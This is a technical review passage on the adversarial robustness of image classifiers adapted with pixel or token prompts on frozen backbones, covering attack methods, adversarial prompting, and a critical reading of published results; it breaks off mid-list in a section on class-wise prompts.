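# Adversarial robustness of image models adapted by prompts on a frozen backbone

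## Frozen image models, learned prompts and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of scores, one for each label in its training data. Training a good one takes a large labelled collection, most often ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 labels and about 1.28 million training pictures. People who need a classifier for another job, such as reading traffic signs or sorting X-rays, therefore tend to start from an already trained network. They usually fine-tune it, which means training some or all of its weights further on the new pictures. Visual reprogramming instead keeps the weights fixed, learns one pattern to add to every incoming picture, and uses a rule to translate the old labels into the new ones. The frozen network is called the backbone, and the added pattern is called a pixel prompt.

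An attacker can make an otherwise accurate image classifier return the wrong label by shifting each pixel in a carefully computed direction, by an amount too small to notice. Adversarial robustness is resistance to such attacks. Developers can train a good deal of it into a network, but this somewhat reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about whether the robustness carries over when someone else adapts the network to a new task with a prompt, whether it has to be trained into the prompt, and whether the usual tests measure it properly.

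### Origins and present use

The technique began as an attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) showed that an attacker who knows a classifier's weights can make it perform a different task by surrounding every input with the same learned frame. They made six ImageNet networks count white squares by placing a 36×36 picture of the squares in the middle of a 299×299 frame and reading the output "white shark" as three squares, "ostrich" as ten, and so on. Counting accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%. The same method reached 95 to 98% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 59 to 69% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes.

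The word "adversarial" in that title refers to the motive of whoever writes the frame, such as stealing computing time from a public service. The frame has little in common with an imperceptible perturbation, since its values may be as large as the pixel range allows. Hardening a network against small perturbations barely hindered the reprogramming. One hardened network scored 97.52% on MNIST, compared with 97.53% for its ordinary counterpart. Prompts therefore also work on robust networks, which makes the later research possible.

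In 2022 two groups recast the idea as an efficient way to adapt large models. Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues learned pixel prompts in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, while Jia, Tang and colleagues learned extra vectors to feed into a transformer beside the image in *Visual Prompt Tuning*. Researchers have never settled on a name. "Adversarial reprogramming", "model reprogramming", "visual reprogramming" and "visual prompting" refer to roughly the same pixel-level method, and "visual prompt tuning" usually means the transformer version.

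A survey by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, lists applications in medical imaging, remote sensing, robotics, industrial inspection and driving. Pixel prompts are still less accurate than other lightweight methods, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, who got better results by adding the prompt to an inner layer of the network. Pixel prompts remain in use because they require little from the model's owner. A user who can only send images and read back scores can still learn a prompt by shifting it slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and comparing the two losses. For example, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026), in *Whispering to a Blackbox*, trained a separate network to make small pixel changes to degraded images of text, which cut the character error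 rate of a frozen text-recognition program by 8 percentage points.

### The adapted system as three functions

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, write the whole system as a composition:

prediction = f_out( f_S( f_in(x) ) )

Here x is a picture from the new task, f_in is the input transformation, f_S is the frozen backbone (S for "source"), and f_out is the output mapping. Only f_in and f_out have anything to learn. The input transformation has the form

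f_in(x) = g(x) + δ ⊙ M

where g brings the picture to the size the backbone accepts, δ is the learned pattern, M is a mask, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where M is 0 the pattern has no effect, and where M is 1 it has its full effect. The main variants differ in g and M.

With padding, g places the small picture in the centre of a larger canvas of zeros. M is 0 over the picture and 1 around it, so the prompt forms a border and leaves the picture's pixels unchanged. The drawback is that a 32×32 picture fills only 2% of a 224×224 canvas. With a full-image prompt, g enlarges the picture by interpolation, M is 1 everywhere, and the prompt lies over the whole picture. In one intermediate version, Bahng and colleagues enlarged the picture and then laid a frame 30 pixels wide over its edges.

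Whether padding or a full-image prompt works better depends on the task. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, compared them on a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes each patch as a vector. On CIFAR-10, padding gave 62.4% accuracy and the full-image prompt 95.8%. On a dataset of textures, padding did better, with 43.7% against 37.7%, probably because a pattern laid over the whole image disturbs the texture the network has to classify.

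Cai and colleagues also proposed masks that depend on the image, because a single mask for all images raised the training loss on some of them. A small convolutional network takes the enlarged image and produces a mask with separate values for red, green and blue, and this mask scales the shared pattern δ. On a ResNet-18, a small convolutional backbone, the change raised average accuracy over eleven datasets from 46.9% to 52.5%.

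If the mask is fixed, the prompt adds the same constant to every input. As Elsayed and colleagues pointed out in 2018, this could not change the task of a linear model, because it would only shift the scores by a fixed amount without changing how the model responds to the picture. Reprogramming works because deep networks are nonlinear, so the pattern in the border changes how later layers respond to the picture in the middle. By the same mechanism, a prompt can change how the network responds to an attacker's perturbation.

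The output mapping turns the backbone's 1,000 scores into, say, 10. There are four common ways to build one:

- Random mapping assigns each new label an arbitrary old one before training starts, as in the square-counting experiment.
- Frequency-based mapping runs the new training pictures through the backbone without a prompt and counts how often each old label comes up for each new class. It pairs off the old and new labels with the highest count, removes both from the table, and repeats until every new class has a partner.
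- Iterative mapping redoes that count in every round of training, with the current prompt in place.
- A learned linear layer computes each new score as a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant, and learns the weights by gradient descent.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) introduced iterative mapping in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*. They noticed that the best pairing of new classes with old labels changes as the prompt is trained. With the trained prompt, some classes in a flower dataset mapped to old labels, including "egret" and "paper towel", that the count without a prompt had not selected. Recomputing the pairs raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on the flower dataset and by 6.7 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart to CIFAR-10.

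All four mappings have the form W·s + b, where s is the vector of old scores. In a one-to-one mapping, W contains only zeros and ones and b is zero, so a ten-class task uses only ten of the 1,000 scores. The linear layer can use all 1,000, so it has considerably more capacity. Comparisons between prompts are therefore hard to interpret when the output mappings also differ.

### How small a prompt is

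When a 32×32 colour picture is padded to 224×224, the canvas holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The picture occupies 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, which leaves 147,456 for the prompt. A linear mapping from 1,000 labels to 10 adds 10,000 weights and 10 constants, or 10,010 parameters, for a total of 157,466 learned numbers. ResNet-50, a common convolutional backbone, has about 25 million weights, ViT-Base has 86 million and ViT-Huge has 632 million. The table compares several kinds of learned component with ViT-Base.

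| Learned component | Parameters | Relative to ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Padding around a 32×32 picture | 147,456 | 0.17% |
| Full-image prompt, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.18% |
| Frame 30 pixels wide | 69,840 | 0.08% |
| One-to-one output mapping | 0 | 0% |
| Linear mapping, 1,000 labels to 10 | 10,010 | 0.01% |
| 50 token prompts, first layer only | 38,400 | 0.04% |
| 50 token prompts at each of 12 layers | 460,800 | 0.5% |

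Image-dependent masks add few more parameters. The mask generator that Cai and colleagues built for ResNets has 26,499. Training so few parameters mainly saves storage, because one copy of the backbone can serve many tasks. Training still takes more computation and memory than the parameter counts suggest. The computer has to carry gradients back through the entire backbone to find out how a pixel in the border should change, and Xiao and colleagues point out that the intermediate results stored for this usually take up most of the memory.

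### Token prompts, adapters, LoRA and linear probing

Pixel prompts are one of several ways to adapt a network without changing its original weights, and robustness research often compares them with the others.

Token prompts are used in transformers. A ViT turns each image patch into a vector, called a token, and in every layer an operation called attention lets each token draw information from all the others. Jia and colleagues added a few dozen learned vectors to the sequence of patch tokens. Wang, Duan and Kong (2025) explain in *Attention to the Burstiness in Visual Prompt Tuning!* that the patches then draw on the prompts as well as on each other during attention, so the prompts change what every patch passes on. In the shallow version, the prompts enter at the first layer and travel through the network like any other token. In the deep version, each layer replaces the previous layer's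 prompts with its own. Both versions also train a new linear classifier on top. Deep token prompts beat full fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks in the original study, a much stronger result than pixel prompts have produced. Later training methods improved on this, and Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on a bird-recognition benchmark from 42% to 77%.

An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into the frozen network. It typically reduces a layer's output to fewer dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the layer's original output. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) learns a correction to some of the weight matrices, each expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768×768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries, a rank-8 correction takes only 12,288 numbers. The original matrix stays frozen, and the network computes with the sum of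 the matrix and its correction.

Linear probing, the simplest method, replaces the backbone's final classifier with a new linear one trained on the features, the values in the layer just before the classifier. A learned output mapping is similar but uses the original classifier's 1,000 scores instead of the features. Bahng and colleagues found linear probing about 40 percentage points more accurate than pixel prompts on ordinary image classifiers. Their prompts used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping, which probably accounts for part of that gap. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the gap was much smaller, with linear probing at 83.1% and pixel prompts at 78.2%.

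### Attacks within a perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without it, the attacker could replace the whole picture. In this literature, ε usually caps the change to each pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows a value of 120 to become anything from 116 to 124. The attacker looks for the perturbation γ within this budget that most increases the loss, which measures how badly the system's scores fit the correct label.

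The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The formula changes every value by the full ε in that direction, which would raise the loss the most if the loss were exactly linear. In real networks the loss is curved, so one large step often overshoots or misses the worst perturbation.

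Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start from the clean picture or, more often, from a random point within ε of it.
2. Run the current picture through the system and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
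4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the valid colour range.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the system mislabels the result.

The number in the name is the number of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty. Hua, Gu and colleagues train with PGD-7 in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Seven steps of that size could move a pixel 14/255 from its starting point, nearly twice the budget, so PGD has to clip the change to keep it within ε. Zhou and colleagues train with PGD-10 and test with PGD-20 at ε = 4/255. Their robustness figures are not directly comparable with those of Hua and colleagues, who allow the attacker twice the change per pixel.

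Poorly chosen settings weaken PGD and make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of four attacks, so that testers don't have to choose these settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it changes random square regions and keeps the changes that lower the model's score. A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four. The measured robustness is still an upper limit, since a better attack may exist. A firm lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction for a given picture.

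Papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test pictures that the system classifies correctly under attack. Some instead report conditional robust accuracy, which counts only the pictures that the system classified correctly before the attack. The two measures can rank systems in opposite order, because a system that gets only the easy pictures right can still score well on the conditional measure. Zhou and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 pictures and put them through a backbone hardened against attack. With a random mapping, the system reached 35.7% accuracy on clean pictures and 19.6% under attack. With a learned linear layer, it reached 67.7% and 31.8%. The linear layer gave higher robust accuracy, but the random mapping gave higher conditional robust accuracy, at about 55% to 47%.

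### Adversarial training and TRADES

The standard defence is adversarial training, which solves a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + γ), y) ]

The inner part attacks each training picture, normally with a few steps of PGD. The outer part adjusts the trainable parameters θ so that the model classifies the attacked pictures correctly. When a developer does this during pretraining, θ is all the weights and the result is called a robust backbone. A backbone trained only on clean pictures is called a standard backbone.

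Adversarial training can also be applied at the adaptation stage, where it is called adversarial prompting. The backbone's weights stay frozen, and θ contains only the prompt and the output mapping. The outer minimization therefore adjusts far fewer parameters, perhaps 157,000 compared with tens of millions in pretraining. The inner maximization takes no less computation, since PGD-10 needs ten forward and backward passes through the whole backbone before each update of the prompt.

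TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the aim in two. Zhou and colleagues adapt it to prompts by minimising

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + γ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises any difference between the system's outputs on the clean and attacked pictures, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. This second term does not use the correct label, so it rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and stability, and Zhou and colleagues use the common value of 6.

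### What a white-box attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which for a prompted classifier means the backbone's weights, the method of padding or enlarging the picture, the pattern δ with its mask, and the output mapping. The attacker can run a full-pipeline attack, which backpropagates the gradient of the new task's loss through the output mapping, the backbone and the input transformation to the original picture.

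Zhou and colleagues add the perturbation to the image before they apply the prompt. With padding, the attacker can therefore change only the 3,072 values in the centre. An attacker who could alter the finished 224×224 input could change 49 times as many. When the image is enlarged, the attacker still chooses 3,072 changes, but interpolation spreads them across the whole input. With an image-dependent mask, the perturbation also changes the mask, so the attacker has to compute gradients through the mask generator too.

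Real attackers may not know this much. The backbone is often a public download, as were all those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but the owner may keep the prompt and the mapping private, in a file of well under a megabyte. Someone who has only the backbone can try a transferred attack, computing a perturbation against the backbone's old ImageNet labels or against a substitute prompt trained on similar pictures. That perturbation may also work on the real system. Security testers normally assume that the attacker has full knowledge, because a defence that relies on a secret file fails when the file leaks. Even with full knowledge, an attack can be weak if there is gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a fragile system look robust.

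## The view that a robust backbone passes its robustness on

On one view, starting from a robust backbone is enough to get a robust prompted classifier. The weights stay the same during adaptation, so whatever makes the backbone hard to fool on ImageNet photographs should still be there when it classifies traffic signs. This would save a lot of computation. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card takes about an hour on clean pictures and 20 hours with adversarial training. One organisation could do the adversarial training once, and everyone who downloaded the backbone could then learn prompts on clean pictures.

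A backbone's robustness may not carry over to the prompted model, because adversarial pretraining makes predictions of ImageNet labels robust on ImageNet images, and a prompt changes both the images and what the labels mean.

### Prompts on robust and standard backbones

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for inheritance in *Exploring Visual Prompting*. They first compared one standard ImageNet backbone with three robust ones from RobustBench, a public collection of hardened models. On each backbone, they trained pixel prompts for flowers, textures and house-number digits, using either a random or an iterative output mapping. Prompts on the robust backbones had a good deal of resistance to attack, while those on the standard backbone had none. The prompts were trained only on unattacked images, so the resistance must have come from the backbone.

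Their larger experiment used four robust backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-2 (a ResNet-50 with wider layers) and ViT-S (a small Vision Transformer). An earlier version of the work, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), had already reported the results for the three ResNets. The experiment used eight datasets, with between 10 and 196 classes, and the one-step FGSM attack. With ResNet-50 and random mapping, the system still correctly classified 74% of the traffic signs and 67.5% of the digits under attack, counting only images it had classified correctly without the attack.

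Prompts on robust backbones were much less accurate on clean images than prompts on standard ones. With ResNet-50 and random mapping, accuracy on traffic signs was 45.7% on the standard backbone and 12.0% on the robust one. With ViT-S and iterative mapping, accuracy on flowers was 77.5% on the standard backbone and 14.3% on the robust one. Elsayed and colleagues had seen almost no loss when they reprogrammed a hardened network to classify MNIST digits, but that task is much easier. Li and colleagues also found no clear relation between how well a robust backbone did on ImageNet and how well its prompts did on other datasets, so picking the most robust backbone available may not help.

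### Why the prompts show recognisable shapes

A prompt learned on a standard backbone looks like noise, but Li and colleagues found shapes and textures in prompts learned on robust backbones, including something like a bird in a prompt for flowers and a letter Z in one for house numbers. This happened with every robust backbone, mapping and dataset they tried, and they took it as a clue to how a prompted model inherits robustness from its backbone.

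The argument for this view starts with how a prompt is trained. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the prompt's pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, so the finished prompt is roughly a sum of many gradients with respect to the input. Earlier research had found that these gradients look like noise in a standard network but follow visible features of the picture in a robust one. The usual explanation is that a standard network relies partly on patterns too faint for people to see, which an attacker can overwrite with a tiny change, and that adversarial training pushes a network towards larger features. If the prompt consists of these larger features, the adapted system presumably uses them too.

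It is plausible that a robust backbone passes its robustness on, but the gradient pictures are weak evidence for it. Because the weights are frozen, the gradients would probably look the same whether or not the model's predictions on the new task were stable. Li and colleagues also did not test whether prompts with clearer shapes resist attack better.

Xing and colleagues analyze the idea mathematically in a two-layer network. They treat each picture as a mixture of a few active features from a long list, and each hidden unit switches on when the features it has learned are strong enough. After ordinary training, a unit may respond to several features, so when one active feature switches it on, an attacker can exploit all the others. Adversarial training leads almost every unit to learn a single feature, an effect known as feature purification. Units for absent features then stay off, so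 the attacker cannot exploit them.

When purification is complete, a new output layer trained only on clean data is provably robust. An attack of size ε raises the loss in proportion to ε√k, where k is roughly the number of active features. Ordinary pretraining can produce a network that does just as well on clean data but far worse under attack. In a CIFAR-10 test, an adversarially pretrained ResNet-18 with a last layer trained on clean data had 42.9% robust accuracy, not far below the 49.5% of a network adversarially trained throughout.

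The proof assumes that the old and new tasks share the same features, and that assumption matters in practice. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, put linear classifiers on a robust ImageNet backbone and measured robust accuracy of 85% on photographs of scenery but 0% on small greyscale images of clothes. The proof also assumes that only the output layer changes. A pixel prompt instead changes the input, which may activate hidden units that the image alone would not.

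### Prompt Boundary Loosening

Li and colleagues attribute the low clean accuracy to the robust backbone's complicated decision boundaries, which the prompt has to work with because the weights are frozen. A larger prompt helps little. They therefore leave the prompt alone and change what happens to the backbone's scores, in a method they call Prompt Boundary Loosening:

1. Run the prompted picture through the backbone and collect its scores, of which an ImageNet model has 1,000.
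2. Split the list of scores into blocks of equal size.
3. Keep the highest score in each block and discard the rest.
4. Apply the random or iterative mapping to this shorter list, so that each new class has a block as its partner instead of a single old label.

Suppose a backbone has eight old labels and gives a picture the scores

(0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.02, 0.20, 0.08, 0.15, 0.10).

The new task has two classes, cat and dog, and the picture shows a cat. Without loosening, the mapping might pair cat with the first old label and dog with the third. Cat then scores 0.05 and dog 0.10, and the system gets it wrong. With blocks of two, the list becomes

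(0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15).

If cat has the first block and dog the second, cat wins by 0.30 to 0.10. The backbone had responded strongly to the picture under the second label, which the one-to-one mapping left out. Pictures from one new class often spread over several old labels, so a block can catch more of them than a single label can.

The paper is inconsistent about the method's one setting, the loosening factor T. In the equations, T is the number of blocks, which would be 4 in the example. But in the experiments, T = 1 means no loosening, whereas a single block would leave only one number, which is not enough to tell two classes apart. The values listed in the 2023 version for the ResNet results show that T must be the number of scores in each block. T was 3 for Flowers102, and three blocks could not be matched to its 102 classes. For StanfordCars, T was 5, which gives 200 blocks, just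 enough for its 196 classes.

The two versions also differ in how they form the blocks. The equations group neighbouring scores, while the 2025 text describes combining scores at random. Neighbouring classes in ImageNet's list are often related, such as breeds of dog, so the choice could affect the results.

Taking the maximum should do little harm to robustness. If an attack can't change any single score by more than a certain amount, it can't change the maximum of a block by more than that amount either. But loosening can bring the scores of two competing classes closer together, which makes an attack easier. Clean accuracy rose in 62 of the 64 combinations of backbone, dataset and mapping, usually by a few percentage points. On pictures of pets, for example, the accuracy of ResNet-50 with iterative mapping rose from 27.2% to 33.7%.

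### Robustness as a share of all images

In both versions, Li and colleagues report conditional robust accuracy, which leaves out the images that the system got wrong before the attack. A system that gave every image the same label would score 100% on this measure. Multiplying the conditional figure by the clean accuracy gives robust accuracy over all test images.

(The paper's printed formula for "standard accuracy" actually counts pictures that are still correct after the attack, which would make the multiplication wrong. It has to be a misprint. Taken literally, it would mean that ViT-S classified 217% of the satellite images correctly before the attack.)

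The table does the conversion for ResNet-50. All figures are percentages, and the first four columns of results use random mapping.

| Dataset (classes) | Clean accuracy | Conditional robust accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, loosened | Robust accuracy, iterative mapping, not loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, satellite images (10) | 53.05 | 43.59 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| SVHN, house numbers (10) | 30.18 | 67.50 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
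| GTSRB, traffic signs (43) | 11.95 | 74.35 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 4.97 | 66.26 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Flowers102 (102) | 4.30 | 40.57 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| DTD, textures (47) | 4.55 | 25.97 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| OxfordPets (37) | 3.60 | 14.39 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| StanfordCars (196) | 0.56 | 6.66 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Most of these systems are close to useless, with or without an attacker. On Flowers102, the 40.57% comes from 43 surviving pictures out of 2,463. On StanfordCars, loosening raises the number of surviving pictures from 3 to 11 in a test set of 8,041, which accounts for the apparent tripling of robustness from 6.66% to 20.37%. The 20% on house numbers is also unimpressive, because the digit 1 makes up about a fifth of that test set and a program that always answered "1" would do about as well. The best case for inheritance is satellite images, where the system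 with the robust backbone is right about half the time on clean pictures and a quarter of the time under attack.

Li and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that loosening lets the model classify more pictures correctly, so more pictures are attacked and the conditional figure is harder to keep high. They are right about the effect. On house numbers, loosening lowered the conditional figure from 67.50% to 59.08%, although the share of all pictures that survived stayed at about 20%. The model classified another 4.5% of the pictures correctly after loosening, but the attack undid nearly all of that gain. This is a good reason to report robust accuracy over all pictures instead, because newly correct pictures can't lower it.

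Loosening looks better when robust accuracy is measured over all pictures, where it fell in only four of the 64 combinations, while the conditional figure fell in 17. After the conversion, the paper's two examples also no longer support its conclusion that a better output mapping doesn't necessarily help a prompt inherit robustness. In both examples, on ResNet-18, iterative mapping had a lower conditional figure than random mapping. Over all pictures, iterative mapping was ahead, by 24.4% to 23.6% on satellite images and by 7.6% to 2.7% on CIFAR-100. The conclusion still holds, because random mapping stays ahead over all pictures on house numbers, by 23.1% to 21.3% on ResNet-18 and by 20.4% to 17.9% on ResNet-50.

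Li and colleagues also tried adversarial prompting on the robust ResNet-50. Each round of training took about six times as long, which they call "intolerable". The results over all pictures were mixed. On flowers, robust accuracy was 6.1% with an ordinary prompt, 7.8% with loosening, 8.6% with adversarial prompting and 10.1% with both. On textures and pets, loosening alone did best, with 10.4% and 12.9%, and adding adversarial prompting lowered robust accuracy slightly.

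### What a one-step attack can establish

A model is not robust on an image that FGSM causes it to misclassify, so the finding that prompts on standard backbones have no resistance is reliable. But PGD might break many of the images that survive FGSM within the same budget, so the robust accuracies above are upper bounds, possibly loose ones. Li and colleagues also don't give the budget, so readers can't compare their figures with those from other studies.

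Gradient masking is also a concern in the first comparison, because one of its three robust backbones came from Wong and colleagues' fast adversarial training, which uses single-step attacks. Networks trained this way sometimes withstand the single-step attack but fail against PGD. Zhou and colleagues tested robust and standard backbones, each with ordinary and adversarial prompting, against 20-step PGD, so their results are a better guide to how much robustness a prompted system inherits.

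### Transformers that adapt from examples

The best theoretical support for inheritance comes from in-context learning, in which a transformer receives labelled examples of a new task along with the image to classify, and adapts without changing its weights. As with a visual prompt, everything specific to the task enters through the input.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, asked whether adversarial pretraining on many tasks would make a transformer robust on an unseen task, given only clean examples of that task. They analysed a single-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear functions, on tasks with two classes. The inputs have robust features of typical size α and non-robust features of a much smaller size β. The attacker can shift every feature by about β.

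After ordinary pretraining, the transformer gives all features equal weight, so many small shifts can add up to a wrong answer. After adversarial pretraining, it weights each feature by how strongly it correlates with the label in the examples, which favours the robust features. Up to constant factors, the transformer becomes vulnerable when the ratio of non-robust to robust features exceeds α/β after ordinary pretraining, or (α/β)² after adversarial pretraining. With α = 160/255 and β = 8/255, these limits are 20 and 400. If there are even more non-robust features, adversarial pretraining can fail completely, with the best single-layer transformer outputting zero for every input.

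In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93%. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, it raised robust accuracy only from 21% to 34%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a stronger result for transformers with several layers. Each task has two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class, and tasks differ in how the clouds are rotated. For clean inputs, the best classifier weights feature i by μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the feature's average size and λᵢ its variance. Under attack, the best weight is

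μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the perturbation budget. Take a strong, noisy feature with μ = 1 and λ = 1, and a faint, very regular one with μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Without an attacker their weights are 1 and 10, so the faint feature dominates. With τ = 1 they are 0.5 and about 0.1, and the strong feature dominates.

Kumano proves that an adversarially pretrained transformer with enough layers approaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on a new task. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T + 1/N, where T here is the number of pretraining tasks and N the number of clean examples. An ordinarily pretrained transformer keeps a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in simple cases where the two sets of weights point the same way. The doubts about FGSM don't apply to these proofs because the models are linear in the image they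 classify, so their gradient is the same everywhere and a single step finds the worst perturbation exactly.

The robust transformer is again less accurate on clean inputs. In one comparison, it needs a number of examples proportional to the square root of the number of features, while the non-robust one needs a single example. Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes that were not used in pretraining. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The attacker in this test altered a 512-number summary of each picture instead of its pixels.

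These results show that robustness can carry over to new tasks without further adversarial training, at least when the tasks resemble each other. They are less informative about prompts on ImageNet backbones, because both studies pretrain the transformer on many tasks, with examples in the input and an attack on the query. This trains it for the kind of adaptation that comes later. A robust ImageNet classifier has learned to resist attacks on only one task and was pretrained without prompts.

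## The view that robustness has to be trained into the prompt

Li and colleagues found that a prompt inherits no robustness from a standard backbone, and most downloadable image models are standard backbones. On the second view, robustness therefore has to be trained into the prompt. This would be convenient, since the user could train the prompt once and then add it to every picture with almost no extra computation.

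### The objective of adversarial prompting

Written out with the prompt and the output mapping in place, adversarial prompting solves

min over δ, W, b of the average of [ max over ‖γ‖ ≤ ε of L( W · f_S( g(x + γ) + δ ⊙ M ) + b, y ) ]

where γ is the perturbation, δ the prompt, and W and b the output mapping. Each round of training first holds δ, W and b fixed while PGD finds a γ for every picture in the batch. It then holds those perturbations fixed and updates δ, W and b, or only δ if the mapping is one-to-one. PGD computes the attack through the current prompt, so the prompt never gets to train against an out-of-date attacker.

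Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic attempt to train robustness into the prompt, in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*. They tried to defend a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images on the same dataset, so they needed no output mapping and learned only the prompt δ. Their loss is the equally weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, and they trained against PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. The table below gives their results in per cent, and its last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

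| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 | Conditional robust accuracy, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 94.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 94.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One adversarial prompt | 27.75 | 16.90 | 16.70 | 60.9 |
| Ten class prompts, trained separately | 19.69 | 13.91 | 13.58 | 70.6 |
| Ten class prompts, trained jointly | 57.57 | 34.75 | 33.63 | 60.4 |

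### Why one pattern is not enough

A single adversarial prompt had low robust accuracy, which Chen and colleagues report as "around 18%" in their text and just under 17% in their table. Guessing would give 10%. The prompt also lowered clean accuracy by 67 percentage points.

They blame the prompt's limited capacity. The same prompt has to be used for every picture, while the attacker computes a new perturbation for each picture after the prompt is fixed. In a linear classifier, for example, a fixed prompt only shifts the scores by a constant, so the attacker can still lower a score w·x by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, whatever the prompt is.

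A prompt can do more in a deep network, where shifting the picture can change the loss gradient ∇ₓL. With a small perturbation of size ε, an attacker can raise the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of that gradient at the prompted picture. A good prompt would therefore have to move every picture to a point where the gradient is small, while still keeping the ten classes apart. This is hard to do with one fixed shift applied to thousands of different pictures, especially on a standard backbone, which was not pretrained to keep the gradients small.

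The prompt also has few trainable values. Chen and colleagues made it 8 pixels wide. If that means a frame over the edges of a 32×32 image, it has 2,304 values, compared with about 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. But the argument that the prompt has too little capacity is informal. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training images, which would help distinguish a prompt that cannot fit the data from one that gradient descent failed to train well.

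### A prompt for each class

Their remedy is to learn ten prompts, one for each class. The class of a test picture is unknown, so they add each prompt in turn and record only the score for that prompt's own class. The highest of these ten scores decides the prediction:

i* = argmax over i of f_i( x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾ )

Here f_i is the backbone's score for class i, and δ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prompt for that class.

Training each prompt separately on its own class worked worse than using a single prompt. A prompt trained only on ships can succeed by making the backbone answer "ship" to any picture. Given a picture of a dog, the dog prompt might give "dog" a score of 0.70 while the ship prompt gives "ship" 0.95, so the system answers "ship". Chen and colleagues compare such a prompt to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that forces a chosen label on any picture that carries it.

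They therefore trained the ten prompts together and added three penalties. For a picture x of class y, these are:

- **Selection.** max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ⁽ᵏ⁾) − f_y(x + δ⁽ʸ⁾). This is high when some wrong class, helped by its own prompt, beats the right class with its own prompt. In the example it is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.
- **Mismatch.** f_i(x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f_y(x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾), for every prompt i that belongs to another class. This is high when a prompt pulls the picture towards the prompt's class. If "dog" scores 0.02 under the ship prompt, the penalty for that prompt is 0.93.
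- **Matching.** max over k ≠ y of f_y(x + δ⁽ᵏ⁾) − f_y(x + δ⁽ʸ⁾). This is high when the right class scores better under a wrong prompt than under its own.

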